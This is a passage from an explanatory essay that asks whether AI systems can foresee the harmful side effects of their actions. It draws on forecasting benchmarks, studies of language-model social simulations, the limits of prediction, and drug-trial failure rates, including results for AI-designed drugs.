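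They still expect surprises. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes unpredictable social effects as typical of powerful technologies, from cars to social media. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers, they write, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. They therefore want institutions that can respond to harms nobody foresaw. On this view, the record of past technologies predicts that AI will cause plenty of unintended harm, but slowly enough for people to adapt.

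Many people who work on AI expect it to change the world much faster than electricity or the internet did. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes their view that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and that the resulting systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. Williams notes that people with impressive forecasting records take this view seriously.

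Narayanan and Kapoor have moved partly toward this view. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, though they admitted that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By November 2026, measuring progress toward self-improvement was one of their main research goals. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects on society. As evidence that self-improvement has not been achieved, they cite a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents.

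Slow economic change would limit the number of actions AI systems take, and so the total harm, but it offers less protection against a sudden accident. The guide concedes that companies can now release a new AI feature to all their customers instantly, whereas people in the 1990s got the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper. It argues that instant release has sped up real adoption only slightly. But if a thousand hospitals already use an agent, one faulty update can reach all of them overnight, even if medicine as a whole takes decades to change.

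### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Comparing AI to a single past case is an analogy, and Barnett (2024) thinks people rely on analogies far too much. His examples in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* include comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and visiting aliens. He particularly objects to one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared training an AI system to raising a chimpanzee that might be charming when young but tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. Both animals illustrate possible outcomes without showing which is likely, and he suspects that people choose whichever suits their conclusion.

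Barnett accepts one use of analogies as evidence, which is to help establish a base rate after searching for all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way. Citing chlorofluorocarbons alone doesn't meet this standard, because dozens of other refrigerants and solvents may have done no comparable harm.

David Manheim, replying to the post, said that Barnett had no better method to offer. Barnett calls his own forecast, in which people shape AI systems to fit into society, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Manheim objected that this forecast also rests on intuition, and that an analogy at least makes the reasoning visible. Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested giving each analogy a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between them. This is a good rule for conversation, but comparing AI with two hand-picked animals still doesn't establish a base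 rate.

Lawmakers also have to choose what to compare AI to. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which existing policies treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and the resulting rules overlap and often contradict each other.

### A scheduling agent in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to take over its 200,000 bookings a year. The managers ask how many patients it will harm in its first year by delaying needed care. They could compare the agent to a software update, a new medical device or a new employee. The rates below are invented to show how the choice of comparison affects the answer.

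| Reference class | Rate of harmful faults | Exposure in the first year | Patients harmed per fault | Expected patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates | 1 in 100 updates | 12 updates | 50 | 6 |
| New medical devices | 1 in 20 devices | 1 device | 2,000 | 100 |
| New staff | 1 in 10,000 bookings | 200,000 bookings | 1 | 20 |

The raw rates differ by a factor of 500, but they aren't comparable because they count faults per update, per device and per booking. When the managers convert them to patients harmed per year, they differ by a factor of about 17. The risks also differ in kind. New staff would harm about 20 patients in a typical year, while a new device would usually harm nobody but one time in 20 would harm 2,000.

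Four features should decide how much weight each class of past cases gets, and each affects a different term in the formula for total harm. The first is the mechanism, or how the agent goes wrong, which affects the chance of harm per action. If the agent misjudges how urgent a patient's message is, it is making a clerk's mistake, so new staff are the best comparison. If its behavior changes because the supplier replaced the underlying model overnight, software updates are a better comparison. A flaw that affects one group of patients at every hospital is more like a defect in a device.

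Feedback affects whether people catch a mistake in time. Two patients who arrive for the same slot will complain at once, but a patient whose cancer checkup the agent has moved back three months may not know anything is wrong. Suppose new clerks make a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 bookings and their colleagues catch nine out of ten. If the agent makes mistakes equally often but people catch only half of them, it will harm 100 patients a year instead of 20. The clerks' record would then understate the harm from the agent, even though it correctly predicts how often the agent errs.

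Harm is more severe when it cannot be reversed. The hospital can restore an earlier version of the software in minutes, and yesterday's schedule if the appointments have not yet passed, but it cannot give a patient back three months in which a tumor grew. The record of software updates is therefore too reassuring if it consists mainly of faults that engineers could undo.

The agent takes more actions than any one clerk because it handles every booking. For one hospital, multiplying the clerks' error rate by 200,000 bookings may be good enough. A regulator responsible for every hospital that uses the same agent should give more weight to past cases involving devices, because a single design flaw can affect all of those hospitals.

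If the managers give new staff a weight of 60%, devices 30% and updates 10%, they should expect the agent to harm about 43 patients in its first year. Swapping the weights for staff and devices raises the estimate to about 67. That difference is large, but much smaller than the one between 6 and 100, so arguing about the features has narrowed the range.

AI tools that hospitals already use would be a closer match than any of the three classes, but one such tool is not enough for a base rate. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software missed two-thirds of cases. That failure is a reason to test a hospital's new agent before trusting it, but it doesn't show how often scheduling agents fail.

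A trial would soon be more informative than any of these comparisons. If the agent were as reliable as new staff, it would harm about two patients in its first 20,000 bookings. If reviewers found ten, that would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the managers should raise their estimate to about 100 patients a year. But the trial could easily miss a flaw that affects only patients with a rare disease. To estimate that risk, the managers would still need to know how often new devices have turned out to have hidden defects.

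## Can AI foresee the side effects of its actions?

A hospital trial reveals an agent's mistakes by letting some of them happen. If the foresight claim is right, a capable enough agent could avoid the resulting harm by predicting it and choosing another plan. Researchers have tested two abilities this would require. Forecasting means putting a probability on a future event, and simulation means trying a plan on a model of the world to see what follows.

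### AI forecasters have caught up with the best people

Researchers often grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a new canal will open by June. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it opens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters want the lowest average over many questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

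Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) built ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Superforecasters easily beat the language models of 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger returned to the subject in October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* At that time, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two.

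Cowen seems to have been right. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%. The institute says "likely" because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

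The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions in the same months. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The organizers combine the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, do the same for the ten best bots, and compare the two. In mid-2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer a 61% probability and giving it 50%. The lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time (p = 0.935).

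The professionals still have some advantage. Four of the ten beat every individual bot that summer, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. So the result applies to the best AI forecasters, and an ordinary chatbot may give much worse probability estimates.

Some former skeptics have changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, when a bot was leading another Metaculus tournament, he thought the models were close to doing so (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

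### An old baseline and copied prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects to the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although experiments have found that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the two-year gap, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for fall 2026.

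This is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals compete again each season. However, the Metaculus result has a wide margin of error. In the spring contest, the data were consistent with anything from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots.

The other objection is that models may be copying human forecasts. Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events, and forecasters can see the current price. One earlier model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. Because the prices are usually accurate, a model can get a respectable score by copying them without working anything out.

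In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much seeing the price raises a forecaster's score. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, always answering 50% earns 50 points. The benchmark's own test models, which lack the tools that competitors use, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries also scored no higher than that.

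Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the copying line, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 4.7 points above it, so copying can't fully explain their parity. But the low scores without a price matter for the foresight claim, because a price reflects the work of many people who have already thought about a question, and no such price exists for a side effect that nobody has thought of.

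An AI that forecast as well as the best people could still make many mistakes. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known answers, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083, which is about what someone would score by being 91% sure every time and right 91% of the time. An agent that checked its plans with that accuracy would be wrong on about one prediction in eleven.

### Someone else wrote the question

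In all these contests, the organizers decide what to ask. Nobody asked in 1930 whether the new refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. If somebody had, even an estimated 1% chance might have prompted chemists to look into it.

The share of harms that a planner foresees depends on both steps:

**share foreseen = share that someone asks about × share of those that the forecaster recognizes**

A better forecaster can't help planners foresee harms they never ask about. Suppose, for example, that planners ask about 60% of the harms a project will cause, and their forecaster recognizes 70% of those. They would foresee 42% of the harms. A perfect forecaster would raise this only to 60%. If the planners kept the original forecaster but asked about 90% of the harms, they would foresee 63%.

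AI could also help come up with the questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, remarks that nobody would ask people to forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, but that for an AI system this takes only a little more computing. Similarly, a system could list 10,000 possible side effects of a plan and estimate the chance of each. This is probably the best reason to expect AI to foresee more than human planners did, since people would lose interest long before finishing such a list.

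Checking a long list of possible side effects produces false alarms. If ten of 10,000 possible side effects are real, and the system catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 100 of its 109 warnings will be false. An agent that dropped every plan with a warning would drop many good ones, so someone has to investigate the warnings, which takes time and sometimes experiments.

The Brier score is also a poor test of whether a system notices unlikely harms. If the true chance of a harm is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% will have an average score of 0.0099, and one who says 0% will average 0.0100. A tournament would need a huge number of these questions to tell the two apart, though the difference matters to anyone using the forecasts to plan. Harms also vary in size, but ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure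 (Yet)*.

Forecasters do worst on AI itself, a subject where events keep breaking with the past. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. One miss at 5% proves little, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

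### What happens if I do this?

A planning agent has to forecast what will happen if it acts, compared with what would happen otherwise. Forecasters call a question with an "if" in it conditional. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect AI to improve gradually on conditional questions, but in November 2026 they thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

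Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an agent. Suppose 20% of the patients a hospital moves to intensive care die, compared with 2% of the others. The right answer to "If we move this patient, how likely is death?" may well be 20%, because hospitals move the sickest people. An agent that attributed the extra 18 points to the move would keep everyone out of intensive care. The agent needs a causal forecast, which compares the same patient's risk of death with and without the move.

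Causal forecasts are hard to grade because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) gets around this with a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like. In a pilot, they changed a simulated country's government to a republic and told the model Claude Opus 4.5 about the change. The model's forecasts became much less accurate. Its accuracy stayed about the same when researchers added an "if" that changed nothing, so the wording of the question does not explain the drop. The test was small and the model is now about a year old, but the result shows that a system can forecast a world reasonably well and still misjudge the effects of an intervention.

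### Language models as stand-ins for people

Most harms from well-meant public policies came about through people's reactions, so a simulation of a policy needs simulated people. Suppose a city wants to know whether a letter comparing a household's water use with its neighbors' would make people use less. Researchers describe a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse with two children, to a language model and tell it to answer as that person would after reading the letter. They do this for thousands of people, then repeat it without the letter. The difference between the average answers is the simulated treatment effect, an estimate of the change the letter would cause.

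In more complex versions, each copy of the model plays one person, and the copies talk, trade or vote over several rounds. The city could then watch for effects that don't show up in individual answers, such as neighbors persuading each other to ignore the letter. A real trial would take months and might harm someone.

In an impressive early result, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could predict the direction of interventions' effects in many social science experiments, and which interventions would have larger effects than others. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, notes that the experiments included unpublished studies, which the model could hardly have memorized, and that it was often more reliable than human experts. But a city that knows which of two letters will persuade residents to save more water still doesn't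 know how much water either letter will save.

Madden also notes that repeated samples of simulated people's answers vary less than a real population's answers would. The average can still be accurate, but the simulation may miss harm to an unusual minority because it contains too few unusual people.

### Knowing an effect and reproducing it

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao et al., 2026) tested whether models that can predict how people react can also act out the reaction. Its benchmark, REFLEX, uses 30 classic experiments from economics, psychology and other social sciences. The researchers first described each experiment to a model and asked which way the intervention would push the result. Then they had copies of the model play the participants, with and without the intervention, and measured what the copies did. The copies were given only what a participant would see, not the expected result.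 They tested eight models on all 30 experiments, with five runs per experiment.

The best model was GLM-5.3. These are its average results.

| | Right direction | No effect | Wrong direction | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the result | 27.6 of 30 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.847 |
| Acted out the experiment | 19.8 of 30 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.453 |

The net score is the share of right directions minus the share of wrong ones, so a coin toss would average zero. All eight models scored higher when asked for the direction than when acting in simulation, where the worst scored only 0.140. A government that relied on GLM-5.3's simulations would have expected the opposite of the true effect about one time in five.

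Zheng and colleagues give an example of how a language model's simulation can miss a policy's effect. Suppose people cooperate only if they think it will benefit them, and a policy raises the share who think so from 25% to 75%. The policy then raises cooperation by 50 percentage points. A language model might reproduce these beliefs both with and without the policy but cooperate regardless, because its developers trained it to be agreeable. Its simulation would then show no effect.

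When the researchers gave GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation began, the net score rose only to 0.520, a rise that could be due to chance. Doubling the number of simulated people had the same small effect. Rewording the general instruction to play a role had a much larger effect. Scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across wordings that meant nearly the same thing. A planner who tried several wordings could easily and unintentionally settle on one that made a favorite policy look good.

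The models also did worse when more steps lay between the intervention and its result, as when a change worked through many rounds of interaction instead of directly altering someone's payoff. On experiments about networks and communication, their average net score was 0.011, barely better than a coin toss. This weakness would make side effects harder to find, since they often appear several steps away from what a planner intended. There were only 30 experiments, though, so those with more steps may have been harder for some other reason.

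Because the experiments are classics, the models' training data probably described many of them, and the high scores for direct answers may partly reflect memory. The test may also understate what AI can predict, since the eight models did not include the strongest ones available by late 2026. For now, someone planning a policy would do better to ask a model what will happen than to have it act out the result.

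### Realistic answers can hide wrong effects

A planner can't check a simulation of a new policy against real results, because there are none yet. Planners usually check instead whether the simulated people answer like real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this works. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small, older models received each person's profile and predicted their belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act.

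On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points on average, compared with about 23 for two simple statistical formulas fitted to human data. But the models' predictions of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with only 4.4 for the formulas. Checking only individual answers would therefore have made the two methods look about equally good. The formulas did have an advantage, because they were fitted to human answers that a planner with a new policy would not have.

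Across countries, errors in predicting people's answers had a correlation of just 0.10 with errors in predicting the effects. Adding examples from similar real people to the instructions improved all three models' predictions of individual answers but worsened their predictions of the effects in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error in the predicted effect on people's actions rose from 8 points to 44.

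Part of the problem is that real people often fail to act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among the participants, but 0.39 among the people simulated by OpenAI's model. A planner using the simulation would expect a persuasive message to change behavior far more reliably than it does. Two further experiments, with 20,785 people, confirmed that realistic answers don't reliably indicate that a simulation predicts effects accurately. Newer models may make smaller errors, but a realistic conversation with one would not be evidence that it does.

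Simulated people may also be too nice. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) put simulated people in chatrooms and found them more polite, more cheerful and more alike than real ones. The models also invented too few farm workers and laborers (at most 6.4% of characters, compared with about 40% of the world's workforce) and too many professionals (between 27% and 62%, compared with about 10%). An irrigation scheme tested on such a population might look excellent even if it harmed people who work in the canals, because the simulation would include so few of them.

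These studies tested language models that simulate people, not the world models that LeCun's company is building from sensor data. Those world models may turn out to be better at predicting what a robot's arm will knock over.

### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

Some predictions would remain hard for any system. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *d* days, the forecast stays useful for

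**d × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)**

Suppose a temperature error starts at a quarter of a degree, doubles every two days and makes the forecast useless when it reaches 8 degrees. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Measurements 32 times as accurate would add only ten more days. In the real atmosphere, better measurements help even less, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that this limits forecasts of day-to-day weather to about two weeks.

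Chaos makes particular events harder to predict than averages. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. An agent could therefore know that a plan will cause about ten accidents a year without knowing where or when, and that would often be enough to reject the plan.

A forecast can also fail because people react to it. Suppose a navigation app tells every driver which of two bridges will be faster. If they all believe it and take that bridge, it becomes the slower one, so the app is wrong whichever bridge it names. A better app could avoid this by sending half of the drivers to each bridge, which it can do because it controls what the drivers hear. This would be much harder if five rival apps were also giving advice, since each would have to predict what the others will recommend.

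Finally, some facts are missing because nobody has measured them. A brilliant chemist in 1930 might have guessed that a gas as stable as a chlorofluorocarbon would build up in the air, but would have had no instrument sensitive enough to check. The British scientist James Lovelock invented one in the 1950s, and in the early 1970s he found traces of the gas over the Atlantic, far from any factory. His measurements prompted Rowland to ask where the gas ended up. More intelligence helps people decide what to measure and build better instruments, but somebody still has to take the measurements, and a slow harm may take years to show up in them.

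### Why weather forecasts got better

Weather forecasting shows that better models can greatly improve foresight despite these limits. Over roughly the past forty years, the useful range of forecasts has grown by about one day per decade. Errors in the predicted path of a hurricane three days ahead have fallen by more than half since 1990, which gives people more time to leave and saves many others from evacuating needlessly. Since 2023, AI models trained on decades of weather records have matched or beaten the older physics-based models on many measures, using far less computing power.

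Meteorologists have unusual advantages, however. They know the physical laws that govern the weather, and satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere around the clock. The weather also doesn't change in response to forecasts. Above all, forecasters make the same kinds of predictions every day and soon find out if they were right, so they have had thousands of chances to correct their models.

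Some work by AI agents provides quick feedback. When a hospital's scheduling agent predicts which patients will miss their appointments, its developers can check hundreds of predictions by the end of the day and use the results to improve it. But if an agent recommends a new refrigerant, the side effects might not become clear for forty years, by which time the gas would be in hundreds of millions of kitchens.

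## Has better modelling made harmful surprises from new drugs rarer?

Drug companies learn whether their predictions were right more slowly than weather forecasters do, but much sooner than the makers of refrigerants did. For decades they have improved their models of what a molecule will do in the body, starting with tests on cells and animals and later adding computer simulations and, more recently, AI. Regulators require them to try each drug on people before selling it, which is a hard test of the models. The trials also include drugs that hurt nobody, which most collections of unintended harms leave out.

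### What happens to 1,000 new drugs

A drug that does well in cells and animals goes through three phases of human trials. In Phase I, researchers give it to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to check that it is safe and see how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. In Phase II, they give it to patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase III, they compare it with the best existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients or more, according to *When failure should be the option* (2010). Regulators then decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

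Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage from 2014 to 2023. At those rates, 1,000 drugs entering Phase I would fare like this.

| Stage | Main question | Share that pass | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and how does the body handle it? | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28% | 132 |
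| Phase III | Does it hold up against existing treatment? | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 92% | 67 |

The share of drugs that fail in trials has not fallen over the long run. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 60 estimates of the failure rate from 25 publications. On average, 90% of drugs that entered trials in the 1960s failed, compared with 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. The team takes these figures as a sign that animal tests predict human results badly, and several of its members work for groups that promote alternatives to animal testing.

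A critic named Groenen suggested, among other explanations, that the failure rate is an economic equilibrium, in which companies respond to better odds by attempting harder drugs until about as many fail as before. Filipova's team replied in *Six decades of evidence* (September 2026) that Groenen had not shown this to be the main cause. But Norstella also attributes part of the recent decline to companies moving into diseases where the science is harder. If that is right, the models could have improved a great deal without changing the failure rate. The surprise claim depends on a similar idea, that people will give more capable systems newer and harder problems.

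### Most failed drugs fail because they don't work

A failed trial usually means a drug didn't help. Richard Harrison, a drug industry researcher, counted the reasons companies gave for 174 failures between Phase II and the regulator's review in 2013–2015. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports that 52% of the drugs failed for lack of effect and 24% for safety. Another 21% failed for strategic or commercial reasons.

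Combining these shares with Norstella's pass rates gives a rough base rate for harmful surprises. About 14% of drugs that enter Phase II reach the market, so 86% fail. If 24% of those failures are due to safety, about one in five drugs that enter Phase II turns out to be too harmful. The companies presumably didn't expect this, or they wouldn't have paid for the trial. But many of these drugs didn't seriously injure anyone. Some had a helpful dose too close to a harmful one, and early signs of liver damage in a few blood tests can be enough to stop a trial.

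The share of failures due to safety seems to have fallen slightly. Kola and Landis estimated it at about 30% in an influential 2004 analysis, and it was 28% in 2011–2012 and 24% in Harrison's later analysis. But the share can fall without drugs becoming safer. Suppose companies stop 11 of every 100 trials early, three of them for safety. If they later stop 22 of every 100, with the extra 11 all for business reasons, the share due to safety falls from 27% to 14%, although just as many drugs are harmful.

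Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells AI tools to drug makers, analyzed 3,180 Phase II and III trials that companies ended early between 2013 and 2023. The rate at which companies ended trials early doubled in that period, from 11% to 22%. Most of the increase came from business decisions such as mergers and changes of priority, while safety problems remained "remarkably stable". Some companies may blame strategy when a drug looks dangerous, so the figures could miss some harm. Still, they contain no sign that a decade of better modeling made dangerous drugs much rarer in late trials.

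Better models probably made one kind of failure rarer. Before 2000, according to *Concepts of advanced therapeutic delivery systems*, drugs failed mainly because the body handled them badly, for example by absorbing too little of a pill or clearing the drug from the blood within minutes. Companies then invested heavily in predicting how the body would handle a drug. In Harrison's count, lack of effect, safety and business reasons account for 97% of failures, which leaves at most 3% for failures of this kind. Companies may have recorded a few such cases as lack of effect, since a drug that never reaches the diseased organ won't work. But the change is large, and it came in an area where chemists can test thousands of molecules in the laboratory and check their predictions within days.

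### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Jayatunga and colleagues published a widely cited count of AI-designed drugs in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. Only a minority had results. The table takes its numbers from *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* and adds a 95% interval, which is the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well.

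| | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval | Industry rate, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 47% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 28% |

Ten drugs are too few to show that AI has not helped with the hard part of drug development, though people often cite the Phase II result as evidence of this. If AI had doubled the Phase II success rate, from 28% to 56%, there would still be about a one in four chance of four or fewer successes in ten. If AI had made no difference, there would be a 30% chance of four or more. Researchers would need results from more than 100 drugs to reliably distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 28%.

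The Phase I result is too good to be luck, but AI may not be the only reason for it. The 24 drugs came from a list that included existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and those may already have passed safety tests in people. A team led by the chemist Andreas Bender has also pointed out that most AI-designed drugs act on well-understood disease processes and use familiar chemistry, as reported in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026). Such drugs would be less likely to have safety problems whoever designed them.

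"Success" in Phase I also means that the company decided to continue, which is not quite the same as finding the drug safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after Phase I despite good safety results. A small company with only two or three drugs has a strong reason to continue with one that looks mediocre, while a large company can more easily drop it.

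A newer comparison, in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), deals with part of this problem by looking only at small companies. Their AI-enabled drugs had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above the rate for other drugs from similar companies. In Phase II, the AI-enabled drugs did about as well as the others. Roland argues that if AI were just getting weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. The inference is reasonable, but the group was small and its drugs may still have been the easier ones. If every company could raise its Phase I success rate from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, about 10.6% of drugs would reach the market instead of 6.7%.

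These results are also a poor guide to what current AI can do. A drug that had finished Phase II by 2023 came from the AI tools of several years earlier, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Drugs designed with today's best systems will take years to produce comparable results.

### Rentosertib and SGR-2921

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase II trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which patients tolerated the drug well and benefited more at higher doses. But even if all 71 patients had taken rentosertib, a serious side effect that affects one person in 100 would have had about an even chance of not appearing.

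SGR-2921 was an experimental leukemia drug from Schrödinger, a company whose software simulates how molecules behave. Schrödinger stopped developing it in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy. A simulation can predict how tightly a molecule will bind to its target without predicting everything else it will do in a gravely ill patient. The drug was in an early trial, so few people had taken it.

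Two drugs are too few to calculate a rate of harm, and conventional drugs have killed trial volunteers too. But the SGR-2921 case shows that a drug that passes a computer simulation still needs to be tested on a few people first.

### Why molecules are easier to predict than diseases

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I trials mostly test the molecule, including whether it is toxic and how long it stays in the blood, while Phase II trials test a theory about the disease. A molecule may block a certain protein very well, but patients won't get better if that protein doesn't drive the disease.

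Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, compares this to making keys for the wrong locks. Shaywitz (2026) reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually but thinks people still understand too little human biology for a clever system to find the cures in existing data. Public databases list more than a million molecules that bind to some biological target, but companies have only ever marketed a few thousand drugs.

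Jack Scannell is known for showing that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of spending halved about every nine years. He argues that the most important quality of a laboratory test is its predictive validity, or how well its results match what later happens in people. Speeding up a test that predicts poorly mostly produces more wrong answers.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a company scores many candidate drugs with a laboratory model and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores and the true effects both follow bell curves, then

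**expected true effect of the chosen drug = *r* × expected highest score**

where *r* is the correlation between the laboratory scores and the effects in people. Both the effect and the score are in standard deviations above the average candidate. The highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 on average, and the highest of 10,000 will be about 3.9.

| Correlation with effects in people | Candidates scored | Expected effect of the chosen drug |
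|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 1.5 |

If the correlation between a model's scores and drugs' effects in people rises from 0.4 to 0.6, that helps as much as scoring a hundred times as many candidate drugs. AI makes it cheap to score more candidates. It can also improve the correlation, but only if its training data contain information about what happens in people.

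The same argument applies to predicting harm. Rats and mice are the standard models for toxicity, but *A model-based assay design to reproduce in vivo patterns* cites an estimate that rodent tests correctly predict only 43% of toxic effects in humans. Filipova and colleagues cite another estimate, that animal tests identify just 19% of serious side effects. An AI system that learned toxicity from animal results alone could predict those results perfectly and still miss most serious harms in humans.

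A model can also do well for the wrong reason. The supplement to Bender and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, describes an analysis of which chemical features distinguish bitter substances from others. The top features were pieces of sugar molecules. Many of the bitter substances came from plants, which often attach sugars to their chemicals, so the analysis had largely picked up the substances' origin. Sugar is an obviously wrong explanation for bitterness, but a similar mistake about liver damage would be much harder to notice.

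Better measurements can help. Biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, can show early on whether a drug is reaching its target. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that Pfizer raised its Phase II success rate from 19% to 53% by using them. But researchers first have to establish that a biomarker predicts how patients will do, which can take years for a slow disease. Shaywitz adds that a company that pays for this work may help its competitors as much as itself, so nobody has much incentive to do it.

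### Harms that appear after approval

Trials also miss some harms, especially rare ones. The next table gives the chance that at least one case of a side effect will occur in a group, for several illustrative group sizes.

| People who take the drug | Side effect in 1 of 20 people | In 1 of 1,000 | In 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (Phase I) | 92% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 (Phase II) | Over 99% | 18% | 2% |
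| 3,000 (Phase III) | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 1 million (on the market) | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A drug that gives one person in 10,000 liver failure would probably pass all three phases of trials without causing a case. It would then harm about 100 of the first million patients. Even if a case did occur in a trial, the doctors might not realize that the drug had caused it.

Side effects that resemble common illnesses are harder to trace. A flu vaccine, for example, might have caused extra heart attacks without anyone noticing. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then millions of people had taken it, many of them at an age when heart attacks are common anyway.

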